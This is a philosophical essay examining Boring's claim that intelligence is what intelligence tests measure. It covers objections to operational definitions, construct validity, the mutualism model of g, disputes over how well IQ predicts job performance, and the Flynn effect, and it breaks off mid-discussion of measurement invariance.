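Bridgman wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," where an operation is a procedure such as laying a ruler along a table. Nobody can lay a ruler between the Earth and the Moon, so astronomers time light's trip there and back. Bridgman concluded that these are, strictly, two concepts of length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he let physicists use one name for both as long as the procedures give the same numbers wherever both are possible.

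Psychologists took up the idea more eagerly than physicists did. In 1935 Boring's former student Stanley Smith Stevens argued that psychologists should define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations. He promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Verhaegh found from Boring's comments on the drafts that this phrase and other strong sentences in the paper came from Boring. Stevens held that, for scientific purposes, experiencing something meant reacting differently to different things. A psychologist studying hearing would record whether a listener can tell two tones apart, not what they sound like to the listener.

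Boring went further in a 1933 book on consciousness than he had in 1923. He argued that if a sensation and a brain process always occur together, we should treat them as the same thing, because "a perfect correlation is identity". In a 1946 encyclopedia article he listed operationism among the eight main schools of psychology. But Bridgman had lost sympathy with the movement. He admitted in 1938 that his remark about meaning went too far when people took it out of context, and in 1953 he told a meeting of scientists that he had "created a Frankenstein".

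Boring's sentence about the tests probably became the stock example of operationalism because it is short and because Boring later led the movement. According to Green, the historian Tim Rogers traces operational psychology back to it. People tend to quote it without the words "at the start", which makes it easy to criticize. The psychologist Susana Urbina, for instance, uses it to illustrate a definition that isn't particularly useful.

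The philosopher Elina Vessonen defended a more moderate view in 2021. She holds that scientists can define some concepts by a test, and sometimes should, provided they judge and revise these definitions by criteria like Carnap's, a practice now called conceptual engineering. Her view is easier to defend than Bridgman's remark about every concept, but it still faces five objections.

### Circularity

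If intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, we need to know which tests are intelligence tests. Answering "the ones that measure intelligence" is circular.

An operationalist can avoid the circle by naming the test, as in "Intelligence is the capacity to do well on the army's Alpha test." But this definition doesn't explain why anyone would choose Alpha over a spelling test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that psychologists first valued Binet's scale, one of the earliest intelligence tests, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement, psychologists would have discarded the scale, as they had discarded reaction time. So teachers' everyday concept of intelligence helped to decide which test would later define the scientific concept.

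Psychologists later came to trust the test over the teachers. Suppose a child has an IQ of 135 but three teachers complain that the child is stupid. Cronbach and Meehl say that, if the test was given correctly, psychologists accept the score and look for whatever is spoiling the child's schoolwork or misleading the teachers. They call this a "bootstraps" effect and compare it with the thermometer, which people once checked against their sense of touch. Agreement with teachers can't be the reason for trusting a test over them, so the comparison supports the tests only if they also led to more regular laws, as the thermometer did.

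### Proliferation

If each test defines its own concept, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are tests. L. J. Russell raised this problem against Bridgman in 1928. As Green recounts, Russell argued that if a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation measure different concepts, their agreement means nothing, like a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. Two different rulers would also define two concepts, and so would one ruler on two different days. Hempel later objected that science aims at a simple, unified account of the world, which an endless number of concepts would make impossible.

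Suppose that a year of extra schooling raises scores on one intelligence test but not on another. A strict operationalist has to say that schooling raises one kind of intelligence and not the other, and can't ask what it does to intelligence itself.

Boring replied that different tests mostly agree, but his reply works only if they agree very closely. Suppose one test correlates 0.5 with school marks, and a second test correlates 0.8 with the first, as Alpha did with Beta. The second test's correlation with school marks could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Even if the two tests correlated 0.98, it could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66. Cronbach and Meehl point out more generally that one test can substitute for another only if the differences between them are almost entirely error.

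Vessonen replies that scientists can drop concepts that serve no purpose and connect the ones they keep. Her example is two rating scales for depression, one of which puts more weight on bodily symptoms. Doctors often treat a score of 7 or less on that scale as a sign of recovery, and researchers have calculated the corresponding score on the other. Matching the scores makes studies easier to compare, although the scales define depression differently. It works less well for individuals, since a patient with mainly bodily symptoms may count as recovered on one scale and depressed on the other.

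### Immunity

If a test defines intelligence, it can't measure intelligence badly. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this point about thermometers. If each type of thermometer defines its own concept of temperature, nobody can say that one type is more accurate than another. Suppose a printer mixes up the answer key to an intelligence test, so that markers give points for wrong answers. If the test and its key define the concept, the scores now measure a new concept perfectly, even though we would like to say that they no longer measure intelligence.

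Vessonen accepts that operationalists can't assess accuracy while they keep such a definition. They can still assess precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree, but this is a poor substitute. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is precise, and the test with the wrong key might give people nearly the same scores every time.

A better reply is that the test can't mismeasure the concept it defines, but that concept can still be a bad explicatum by Carnap's criteria. If the test were scored with the wrong key, it would give its lowest scores to many people whom ordinary speakers consider intelligent, so the definition would fail his criterion of similarity. We can also criticise individual scores if we define intelligence, as Boring did, as the *capacity* to do well. A child who scores 85 with a fever and 110 when healthy has the same capacity on both days.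 But we still can't ask whether the test as a whole measures some other attribute that we care about, which is what most people who complain about intelligence tests are asking.

### Arbitrariness

The measurement researchers Andrew Maul and Joshua McGrane object that if psychologists' tests don't have to measure an independently existing attribute, "anything does go". Someone who wants intelligence scores to predict income could keep adding questions about mortgages and investments to the test until they do.

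Vessonen replies that researchers must also satisfy criteria such as similarity and fruitfulness, and that their colleagues will reject a definition that has little to do with the original concept. Evidence limits their choice too, since researchers can choose the test questions but not what the scores will predict.

This is a good reply to the claim that any definition is acceptable, but it leaves room for many definitions. Two tests that differ only in their proportion of spatial puzzles may do equally well by every criterion and still rank some people differently. Passing the usual statistical checks also doesn't by itself show that psychologists had good reasons for choosing a test. Maul made up psychological tests that asked about non-existent properties and found that they would pass common criteria for a valid test.

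### Equivocation

People can define a score narrowly and then discuss it as if it had the everyday meaning. Suppose that someone argues:

1. Intelligence is what this test measures.
2. A good judge needs intelligence.
3. So a good judge needs whatever this test measures.

The first statement is true by definition if "intelligence" has the narrow meaning, and the second is plausible if it has the everyday meaning. But the conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both, and then at least one of the statements needs evidence that nobody has given. Boring complained about a similar slip in the phrase "mental age", under the heading "A Confusion of Meanings".

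Vessonen thinks that psychologists often make this mistake. They begin with a claim such as "outgoing people have higher well-being", test whether scores on two questionnaires are correlated, and report the result as a finding about well-being. She recommends naming the measure in every claim, as in "intelligence as measured by this test". The advice is sound, but the careful wording leaves out intelligence in the everyday sense, which is usually why people care about the result.

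Equivocation is the most serious of the five objections, because the replies to the others make it tempting. An operationalist appeals to the everyday concept of intelligence to explain why this test and not another should define intelligence, but sets that concept aside to explain why the test can't be wrong. Both moves are legitimate, but anyone who has made the second needs new evidence before claiming that the scores matter for the same reasons as intelligence in the everyday sense.

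### Definitions for the time being

Vessonen imagines an early twentieth-century psychologist who has put together a test of memory, vocabulary, mathematical puzzles and social skills. She doesn't know whether people do well on it because of one mental ability, several, or practice at taking tests, so for now she defines intelligence as what the test tests. She may later replace this definition with one that describes whatever explains the scores. Vessonen's point is that a researcher can adopt operationalism out of caution, without denying that there is such an explanation.

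Feest (2025), in *Operationism in Psychology*, treats operational definitions as tools for exploring a subject that researchers don't yet understand. One of her examples is implicit memory, which affects what people do although they aren't aware of remembering. Researchers study it with priming tests, in which they might show people a list of words and later ask them to complete "gar___". People who saw "garlic" are more likely to write it, even if they don't recall seeing it. Psychologists concluded that implicit memory was a separate kind of memory because some people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests.

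In an interview with Sutton (2025), published as *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, Feest said that psychologists used priming tests to find out more about implicit memory, and that what they found could lead them to measure it in other ways. She said most of them never held the naive view that implicit memory is "nothing but" what the tests measure.

Suppose people do well on a supposed test of intelligence mainly because they read fast. Feest's psychologist would say that the test was a poor guide to intelligence and look for a better one. Vessonen's would say that intelligence, as she had defined it, depends mainly on reading speed, and would then probably change the definition. Vessonen prefers her version because the concept can't differ from what the test measures, so nobody has to show that the test measures the right thing. But Feest's psychologist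 can discover a mistake only because the two can differ. Feest's account also seems closer to Boring's essay, since Boring expected observation to extend his definition. The weakness of Feest's account is that researchers have to assume from the beginning that there is something to explore.

### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl proposed a different way to give a psychological concept its meaning. They had worked on an American Psychological Association committee that was drawing up standards for tests. Many tests measured an attribute, such as anxiety, for which psychologists accepted no single behaviour or procedure as a definition. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for the evidence that such a test measures the attribute.

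On their view, saying what an attribute is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws form a "nomological network", from the Greek word for law. Some of them connect the attribute with other attributes, and at least some must connect it with things people can observe. A psychologist who claims that a test measures the attribute uses the network to predict, for example, which groups will score higher, and then checks the prediction.

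Their example is a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, similarities between words, reaction time, dividing a line in half, and telling whether one or two points are touching the skin. Only the first four correlate, so the psychologist drops the others and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Further evidence supports this, as people with low scores have trouble expressing their ideas, fall for bad arguments and misread complicated instructions. But a test in which people copy patterns with blocks, after instructions given only in mime, turns out to depend heavily on the same factor, so the psychologist has to change the concept again.

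This answers the objection that each test needs its own concept, because two tests can measure the same attribute if the laws connect them both to it. It also answers the objection that a test could never be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl cite a rule about coaching. If coaching raises children's test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure.

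Cronbach and Meehl's proposal is close to Carnap's idea of fruitfulness, and they write that the best construct is the one that supports the most inferences, most directly. Unlike Boring's definition, it leaves the concept vague while psychologists know only a few of the laws, and two psychologists who accept different laws may disagree about whether a test is valid. If a prediction fails, they can blame the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required anyone who changes the theory or the test to collect new data. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks of laws to quantify construct validity, as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

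### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this approach puts too much weight on correlations. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, so it helps to predict storms, but it measures air pressure, because changes in air pressure move the needle. On this view, an intelligence test measures intelligence only if differences in intelligence cause differences in the scores, however well the test predicts success at school.

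Borsboom and colleagues conclude that psychologists should study how the attribute affects the answers rather than how it relates to other attributes. For a matrix puzzle, psychologists might investigate how people get from seeing the figures to choosing an answer. This approach makes clear what it means for a test to be valid, but finding out whether a test is valid can be very hard. Different people may solve the same puzzle in different ways, and nobody can see a general factor affecting their answers. There may also be no single attribute that causes the scores, in which case no test could be a valid measure of it.

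### If abilities reinforce one another

Ten years later, Borsboom considered that possibility with Han van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan. Their paper, *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, defends Boring's slogan on the condition that a particular theory of mental development is true.

A factor such as *g* can be interpreted in two ways. In a reflective model, the factor causes the scores, as a room's warmth causes all the thermometers in it to read higher. In a formative model, the factor summarises the scores without causing them, as a share index summarises share prices.

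Psychologists have usually taken the positive manifold as a sign of a common cause, like the temperature of the kitchen. Van der Maas and other colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the model, which comes from the mathematics of animal populations:

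d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the level of one ability, and the left side is the speed at which it grows. *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment, and *aᵢ* is its own rate of growth. *Mᵢⱼ* is the amount of help it gets from another ability *j*, and the sum adds up the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right side is zero. Dividing by *aᵢxᵢ* and rearranging then gives

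*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*.

So each ability's final level is its own limit plus what the others add to it. In the invented example below, each of two abilities adds half its own level to the other.

| | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Femi | 12 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| Grace | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Hugo | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

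The limits in the first two columns have a correlation of zero, but the final levels have a correlation of 0.8, even though the example contains no common cause. With more abilities, much weaker help can produce a substantial correlation. If each of ten abilities adds 0.08 of its level to each of the others, any two of them have a correlation of about 0.58. With only two abilities, the same amount of help would give about 0.16.

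The argument for Boring's slogan then runs as follows:

1. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively.
2. Abilities that reinforce one another can produce these correlations without a common cause.
3. If this is how the correlations arise, *g* is an index and not a cause.
4. No fact determines which tests an index has to include. People choose them for a purpose, such as predicting success at school or work.
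5. So there is no separate attribute for the tests to get right or wrong, and intelligence is whatever they measure.

If *g* is an index, psychologists who change the tests also change what it is an index of. The 2014 article suggests that an index of intelligence might even include the number of books a person owns, if owning books helps abilities to reinforce one another.

### What the slogan depends on

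The second step shows only that mutualism could explain the correlations, and test scores alone may not be enough to establish whether it does. According to van der Maas and colleagues, if every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single common factor that affects all the tests equally. *Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* proposes replacing operational definitions with statistical models that treat a construct as a hidden variable behind people's behaviour. Such models can separate the construct from measurement error, but they can also fit data that arose without a hidden cause.

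The last step also needs more support. The 2014 article compares *g* with health, which has no gene of its own and no particular place in the body. But we don't usually say that health is whatever a health index measures. A doctor can object that an index leaves out blood pressure, because people knew roughly what health was before anyone built an index of it. Likewise, a critic can object that an intelligence test leaves out good judgement, even if *g* is only an index. The argument supports the slogan if "intelligence" means *g*, but it doesn't show that the word does or should mean that.

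The argument would fail at its third step if there were strong evidence of a common cause, because that step applies only if the correlations arise without one. Researchers might find a property of the brain that differs between people and produces most of the correlations between tests. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a century of research has not led to agreement on what *g* is, but this doesn't prove that there is no common cause.

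Evidence that abilities don't help one another would count against mutualism. The model needs only weak links between abilities, so it can accommodate the finding that learning in one area often does little for others. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* seems stable from the age of three, when abilities would have had little time to reinforce one another. Van der Maas and Kan answered that his main premise is wrong.

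Even without mutualism, *g* might still be an index. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that tests correlate because any two of them draw on some of the same basic mental processes. If one test uses processes A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, people who are good at B and C will tend to do well on both, even if no single process is used in every test. Van der Maas and colleagues also allow that a common cause, shared processes and mutualism may all contribute to the correlations. In that case *g* would be partly a cause and partly an index, and the tests could mismeasure the part that is a cause.

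## How fruitful IQ scores have been

We can ask what psychologists have learned from IQ scores without settling whether *g* causes the scores or only summarises them. As Carnap remarked, psychologists dropped some other test-based concepts because they found no laws for them. They kept IQ, and over a century they have linked it to school results, work and length of life. How fruitful this makes IQ depends on how strong the links are and whether the testers built any of them into the tests.

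### Correlations between tests

The positive manifold is probably the best-supported finding in the field. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets, using much the same statistical method for each. He found many narrow abilities, such as spelling and memory span, which clustered into about eight broad ones, such as reasoning and speed. The broad abilities correlated too, so he placed a general factor above them.

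Newer data look similar. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* used four short tests to estimate *g* for 76,783 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. *g* accounted for 38.9% of the variance in the test scores. When the researchers changed some of the tests, the new estimates of *g* correlated at least 0.8 with the original estimates.

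Testers could have produced the positive manifold by discarding every test that didn't correlate with the rest. This probably explains some of its strength, but not all. Thurstone designed tests to separate mental abilities and reported seven in 1938, but his tests still correlated, and he later accepted a general factor as well. One of the four UK Biobank tests measures reaction time, which the early testers had rejected.

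The correlations between tests can change in strength, though. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that they weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018, while scores rose.

### Scores over a lifetime

On 1 June 1932, schools in Scotland gave the same intelligence test to 87,498 children, nearly everyone in the country born in 1921. Decades later, Ian Deary and his colleagues traced and retested some of them. For 106 people, scores at about age 90 correlated 0.54 with scores at age 11. People who live to 90 and volunteer for a study differ less in their scores than the whole age group did, which lowers the correlation. The researchers estimated that it would otherwise have been 0.67.

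Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, combined 205 studies that had tested 87,408 people more than once. For twenty-year-olds who took a second test five years later, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly during childhood and stayed high from late adolescence. This counts against Boring's claim that intelligence is largely settled by age five, since many children's scores still rise or fall relative to their peers' after that.

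### School results and survival

IQ scores are most strongly linked to school performance. In 2007 Deary and colleagues reported on more than 70,000 English children who had taken a reasoning test at 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor in the test had a correlation of 0.81 with a general factor in the examination results. The test's general factor accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics but only 18.1% in art and design. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with 105,185 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades. Deary's figure is higher partly because it relates two factors from which the statistical model has removed measurement error. Teachers' grades probably also depend more on effort and behaviour than national examination results do.

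Scores in childhood also predict survival. In 2017 Catherine Calvin, Deary and colleagues reported on 65,765 people who had taken part in a second Scottish survey in 1947, at age 11. At any age up to 79, people who had scored 15 points higher as children had a death rate about 20% lower. The link held for heart disease, stroke and respiratory disease, among other causes. Smoking and social position later in life explained only part of it.

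### How 0.51 became 0.31

For many years, the most cited estimate of the correlation between mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The two estimates rest partly on the same data, so the dispute is largely about how to correct the correlations.

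The original 0.51 came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, or GATB, which the United States Employment Service had tried out on workers in hundreds of jobs. In jobs of medium complexity, the test scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Hunter corrected this figure twice. One correction was for errors in the ratings, which lower the correlation. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If two supervisors' ratings have a correlation of 0.60, dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 corrects for these errors and gives 0.36.

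Hunter's other correction was for range restriction. Employers want to know how well a test predicts the performance of applicants, but researchers can rate only people who have jobs. If those people differ less in their scores than the applicants did, the correlation among them will be too low. In the same way, height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who is best in a professional team where everyone is tall. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, the corrected correlation is

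*r′* = *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

Hunter had no scores from applicants, so he used the spread of scores among employees pooled from all the jobs. This was about 50% larger than the average spread within a single job. With *U* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.36, the formula gives about 0.50, close to his published figure.

Sackett and colleagues, who had used and taught such corrections, argued that *U* could not be so large. The employers had not used GATB scores to hire anyone, so hiring could narrow the range of scores only indirectly. Suppose an employer hires the top half of its applicants. If it ranks them by the test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. If it ranks them by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the variance falls only to 1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.84 of its original value, so the standard deviation falls to 92%. A *U*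 of 1.5 would require a correlation of at least 0.8 between the test and the way employers actually chose people. The highest correlations the researchers could find between ability tests and other hiring methods were about 0.5.

They therefore kept the correction for supervisors' errors and dropped the one for range restriction, which lowered the estimate from 0.51 to 0.36. Using more data lowered it further. The weighted average across GATB studies of all kinds of jobs, a newer set of GATB studies and two European meta-analyses was 0.31.

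### The defence of the larger figure

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that Sackett's team had reasoned about how hiring should affect scores instead of looking at the scores. The GATB manual reports a standard deviation for every sample, and Hunter had used those figures. The range also narrows when weak workers lose their jobs, strong ones get promoted, and people move towards work that suits them. Ones and Viswesvaran accepted that applicants for a particular job may vary about 10% less than the working population, but thought that making no correction was worse. They rejected the defence that a low estimate is prudent, writing that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

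This is a strong reply, because a measured spread should count for more than a model of hiring. But the measurements differ. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) re-examined 467 technical reports on the GATB and found less restriction than Hunter had. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) also repeated Hunter's method on the newer GATB studies, which covered about 38,000 people. After the 10% reduction, it estimated that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than employees'. The table applies each estimate to Hunter's 0.36.

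| Source of the estimate | Applicants' spread relative to employees' | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 50% larger | 0.50 |
| Hunter, less 10% | 35% larger | 0.46 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, less 10% | 16% larger | 0.41 |
| Newer GATB studies | 6% larger | 0.38 |
| No correction | Equal | 0.36 |

The evidence now favours a small correction over Hunter's large one, though the correction for the older studies is probably not zero. If so, 0.31 is somewhat too low for the twentieth century and 0.51 is much too high.

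Studies from this century give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran had suspected that an early version of this analysis relied too much on studies by people promoting rival tests, but Sackett and colleagues checked and found no sign of that.

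In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 correlations from four periods and attributed the fall to education. Many employers now ask for a degree, so the people who apply for a given job already have similar scores, and a test can't distinguish them as well. In the extreme comparison, mental ability accounted for 42.3% of the variance in job performance in the older data and 2.6% in the recent data (correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16).

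If so, the two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer needs to know how well scores predict performance among the people who apply. A scientist may want to know how much ability would matter if employers hired at random from the whole workforce, and would therefore correct for the filtering by education. The larger correlation could be the right answer to the scientist's question and still overstate how well scores predict performance among the employer's applicants.

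How researchers measure performance also matters. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), Cucina and Hayes cite a United States Army project in which mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with a factor based on supervisors' and peers' ratings, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. If ratings are a poor guide to how well people work, a low correlation with them is weak evidence against the test. But the army measured proficiency partly with tests of job knowledge, which would also favor people who are good at tests.

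Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, including Ones and Viswesvaran, again defended the use of ability tests in hiring and admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025). *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of admissions tests, describes the size of corrections to raw correlations as "actively debated". It reports that Sackett's side would raise a typical raw correlation by up to 30%, and his critics would raise it by 30% to more than 70%.

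### Laws or only correlations

A correlation of 0.31 is easy to overrate. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, it means that of two workers picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.51 this would be 67%, and at 0.22 it would be 57%.

These figures are less fixed than a physical law such as the one for the expansion of gases. A litre of air expands by the same amount for a given rise in temperature in any decade and any country, whereas the link between ability and job performance seems to have shrunk as more people went to university. But the direction of the links is much more constant than their size. In nearly every population studied, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and to get better marks. These are general statements that connect different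 things, though like most regularities in psychology they have many individual exceptions.

They also depend little on the numbers. For example, "People with higher scores tend to live longer" requires only that the test rank people. IQ is a quantitative concept in form, but much of its fruitfulness is the kind that Carnap expected from comparative concepts such as "warmer".

IQ scores have been less fruitful for explanation than for prediction. A low score at 11 doesn't by itself explain a heart attack at 65, although on Hempel's account a law that helps to predict a fact also helps to explain it. The score may indicate the child's health, choices made later in life, or something else that affects both. Psychologists have ideas but no agreed theory of how whatever the tests measure produces the outcomes that the scores predict.

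### Akbay's circle

The philosopher Gökhan Akbay thinks this lack of theory is no accident. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research* (2025), he argues that testers, definers and theorists spent the twentieth century adjusting their work to one another's without an independent check, a process he calls "degenerate bootstrapping".

Binet compared his test with teachers' judgements. Terman, who adapted it for the United States, chose questions and moved them between age levels so that the average child of each age scored 100. The scores came out close to a bell curve. In 1937 he and Maud Merrill removed items that favoured one sex, and judged the new version by its agreement with the old one. He had already used a score to define "feeble-mindedness", drawing the line at an IQ of about 68. Later psychologists extracted broad abilities from the correlations among such tests, and judged new tests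 by how well they measured those abilities. Alan Kaufman based a test on theories about the brain instead, and critics complained that it didn't measure the accepted list of abilities.

Terman saw part of the problem. To build a scale with equal units, he had to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve, but only a scale that already had equal units could have shown that it does. He and Merrill called this "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

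Akbay accepts some circularity at first, because every new science has to start with poor instruments and vague ideas. The earliest thermometers responded to air pressure as well as heat, and there was no correct thermometer to check them against. But better instruments led to a better understanding of heat, which led to still better instruments. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". It got physicists out of the circle because they ended up with a theory of temperature that doesn't refer to thermometers. The theory explains why mercury expands, when a mercury thermometer will be inaccurate, and why an instrument that works on a different principle should give the same reading. According to Akbay, intelligence researchers have nothing comparable. Their tests have become more reliable and less biased, but the contents have hardly changed in a century, and nobody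 can explain how *g* affects an answer.

The best reply points to results that the testers could not have built in. Terman could choose questions that made boys and girls score the same, but nobody chose questions so that high scorers would live longer, and length of life doesn't resemble a test result. School results are weaker evidence, as Akbay notes, because examinations resemble intelligence tests. Supervisors' ratings are more independent, though supervisors may be impressed by the same verbal fluency that the tests reward.

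Genetic studies add further evidence, but it is only partly independent. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* estimated how far the DNA differences linked to one test are also linked to another. Across twelve tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.45, and it fell to −0.07 after the researchers removed a general genetic factor. The 0.45 correlation shows that the overlap between tests is not only a result of shared schooling. The fall to about zero is much less informative, because the researchers calculated the general factor from those same tests.

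So Akbay's charge fails if it means that the scores reflect nothing beyond the tests. It is more convincing as a complaint that no theory explains what the scores measure. Predicting who will die early doesn't show that the tests measure a single attribute, or that "intelligence" is the right name for it. Family income in childhood also predicts survival, but it isn't a measure of intelligence. Akbay hopes that brain research will supply the missing theory, but he points out that researchers still judge a promising brain measure mainly by how well it agrees with IQ, and that people with the same IQ can have quite different brains.

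### Rising scores

The evidence so far compares people born at about the same time. Comparisons between generations give a very different result. Publishers periodically test a new reference population and reset the average score to 100, so average IQ appears constant. But when the same people take an old and a new version of a test, they usually score higher on the old one, because they are being compared with an earlier generation that got fewer answers right. The political scientist James Flynn used such comparisons in 1984 to show that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978.

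Jensen doubted that such gains were gains in *g*. He wanted evidence from large, representative samples of adults, from unchanged tests, and above all from puzzle tests that depend little on schooling. He expected no rise on the puzzle tests. In 1987 Flynn published data from fourteen nations, some of it from armies that had tested nearly every young man in the country. He found gains of 5 to 25 points in one generation, with the largest on the puzzle tests. Scores among Dutch conscripts had risen about 20 points in thirty years.

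Later meta-analyses confirmed the rise. In 2014, Lisa Trahan and colleagues combined 285 studies of people who had taken two tests with different norms, and found an average gain of 2.31 points a decade, according to Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that scores rose worldwide by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. The gain was about 35 points in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and about 25 in crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary).

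The rise has since slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries. Scores fell among German students between 2012 and 2022. In Norway they fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the Norwegian fall also appeared between brothers, so immigration and differences in family size can't be the main cause.

### From rising scores to "scores are not intelligence"

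At three points a decade, scores rise 30 points in a century, so the average person of the 1920s would score about 70 on present norms. Trahan's figure of 2.31 points a decade gives 77. Psychologists commonly use a score below 70 as one sign of intellectual disability. Only about 2% of people now score that low, but by the first estimate about half the population of the 1920s would have. Nobody gave today's tests to adults in the 1920s, so these estimates depend on a chain of comparisons between older and newer tests, but the comparisons would have to be badly wrong for the 1920s average to look normal today.

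The argument against the test-based definition then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is what the tests test, then people who would get the same score on the same test are equally intelligent, whenever they lived.
2. The average person of the 1920s would score about 70 on a present-day test.
3. So, if intelligence is what the tests test, the average person of the 1920s was only as intelligent as someone who scores 70 today.
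4. People who score 70 today often need help with everyday matters such as handling money.
5. The average person of the 1920s managed such matters without help, and was clearly more intelligent than that.
6. So intelligence is not what the tests test.

On the norms of 1952, a 20-point gain would raise the share of Dutch men with an IQ above 130 from about 2% to 25%, and make scores above 150 more than fifty times as common. Flynn argued that a country with that many more brilliant people should have been enjoying a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign that anyone had noticed one. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, he saw only two possibilities, that either children had become much brighter than their parents or IQ tests sometimes measure intelligence badly.

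The Flynn effect brings similarity to ordinary usage into conflict with fruitfulness. Defining intelligence by IQ scores implies something absurd about our great-grandparents, but the definition remains just as useful within one generation. If everyone born in 1990 scores 20 points higher than they would have in 1950, the correlation between their scores and their school marks stays the same. Graham (2001) accordingly warns that the Flynn effect shows how hard it is to compare results over time, but that it is little evidence about the validity of tests within one period.

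### Accepting the result

A defender of the definition can reject the fifth step and hold that people really have become much more intelligent. People also grew taller over the same period, and better food and health care could have improved both bodies and brains. Schooling almost certainly helped too. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

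But old uniforms and doorways confirm that people used to be shorter, whereas nothing outside the tests suggests that half of them used to be intellectually disabled. Some real gain is plausible, perhaps a large one in abstract reasoning, but not a gain of the full 30 points in everything we call intelligence. Flynn (1999) also found groups whose achievements were far higher than their average IQs would suggest, which is hard to explain if IQ scores and intelligence are the same thing.

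### Denying that the scores mean the same

The first step of the argument assumes that a score of 70 means the same in both generations, an assumption psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the attribute get the same scores on average in both groups. A bathroom scale is not invariant if someone resets it between weighing the parents and weighing the children.

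In a model with one common factor, we can write the average score on test *i* for people whose level of the factor is *g* as

*xᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢg*.

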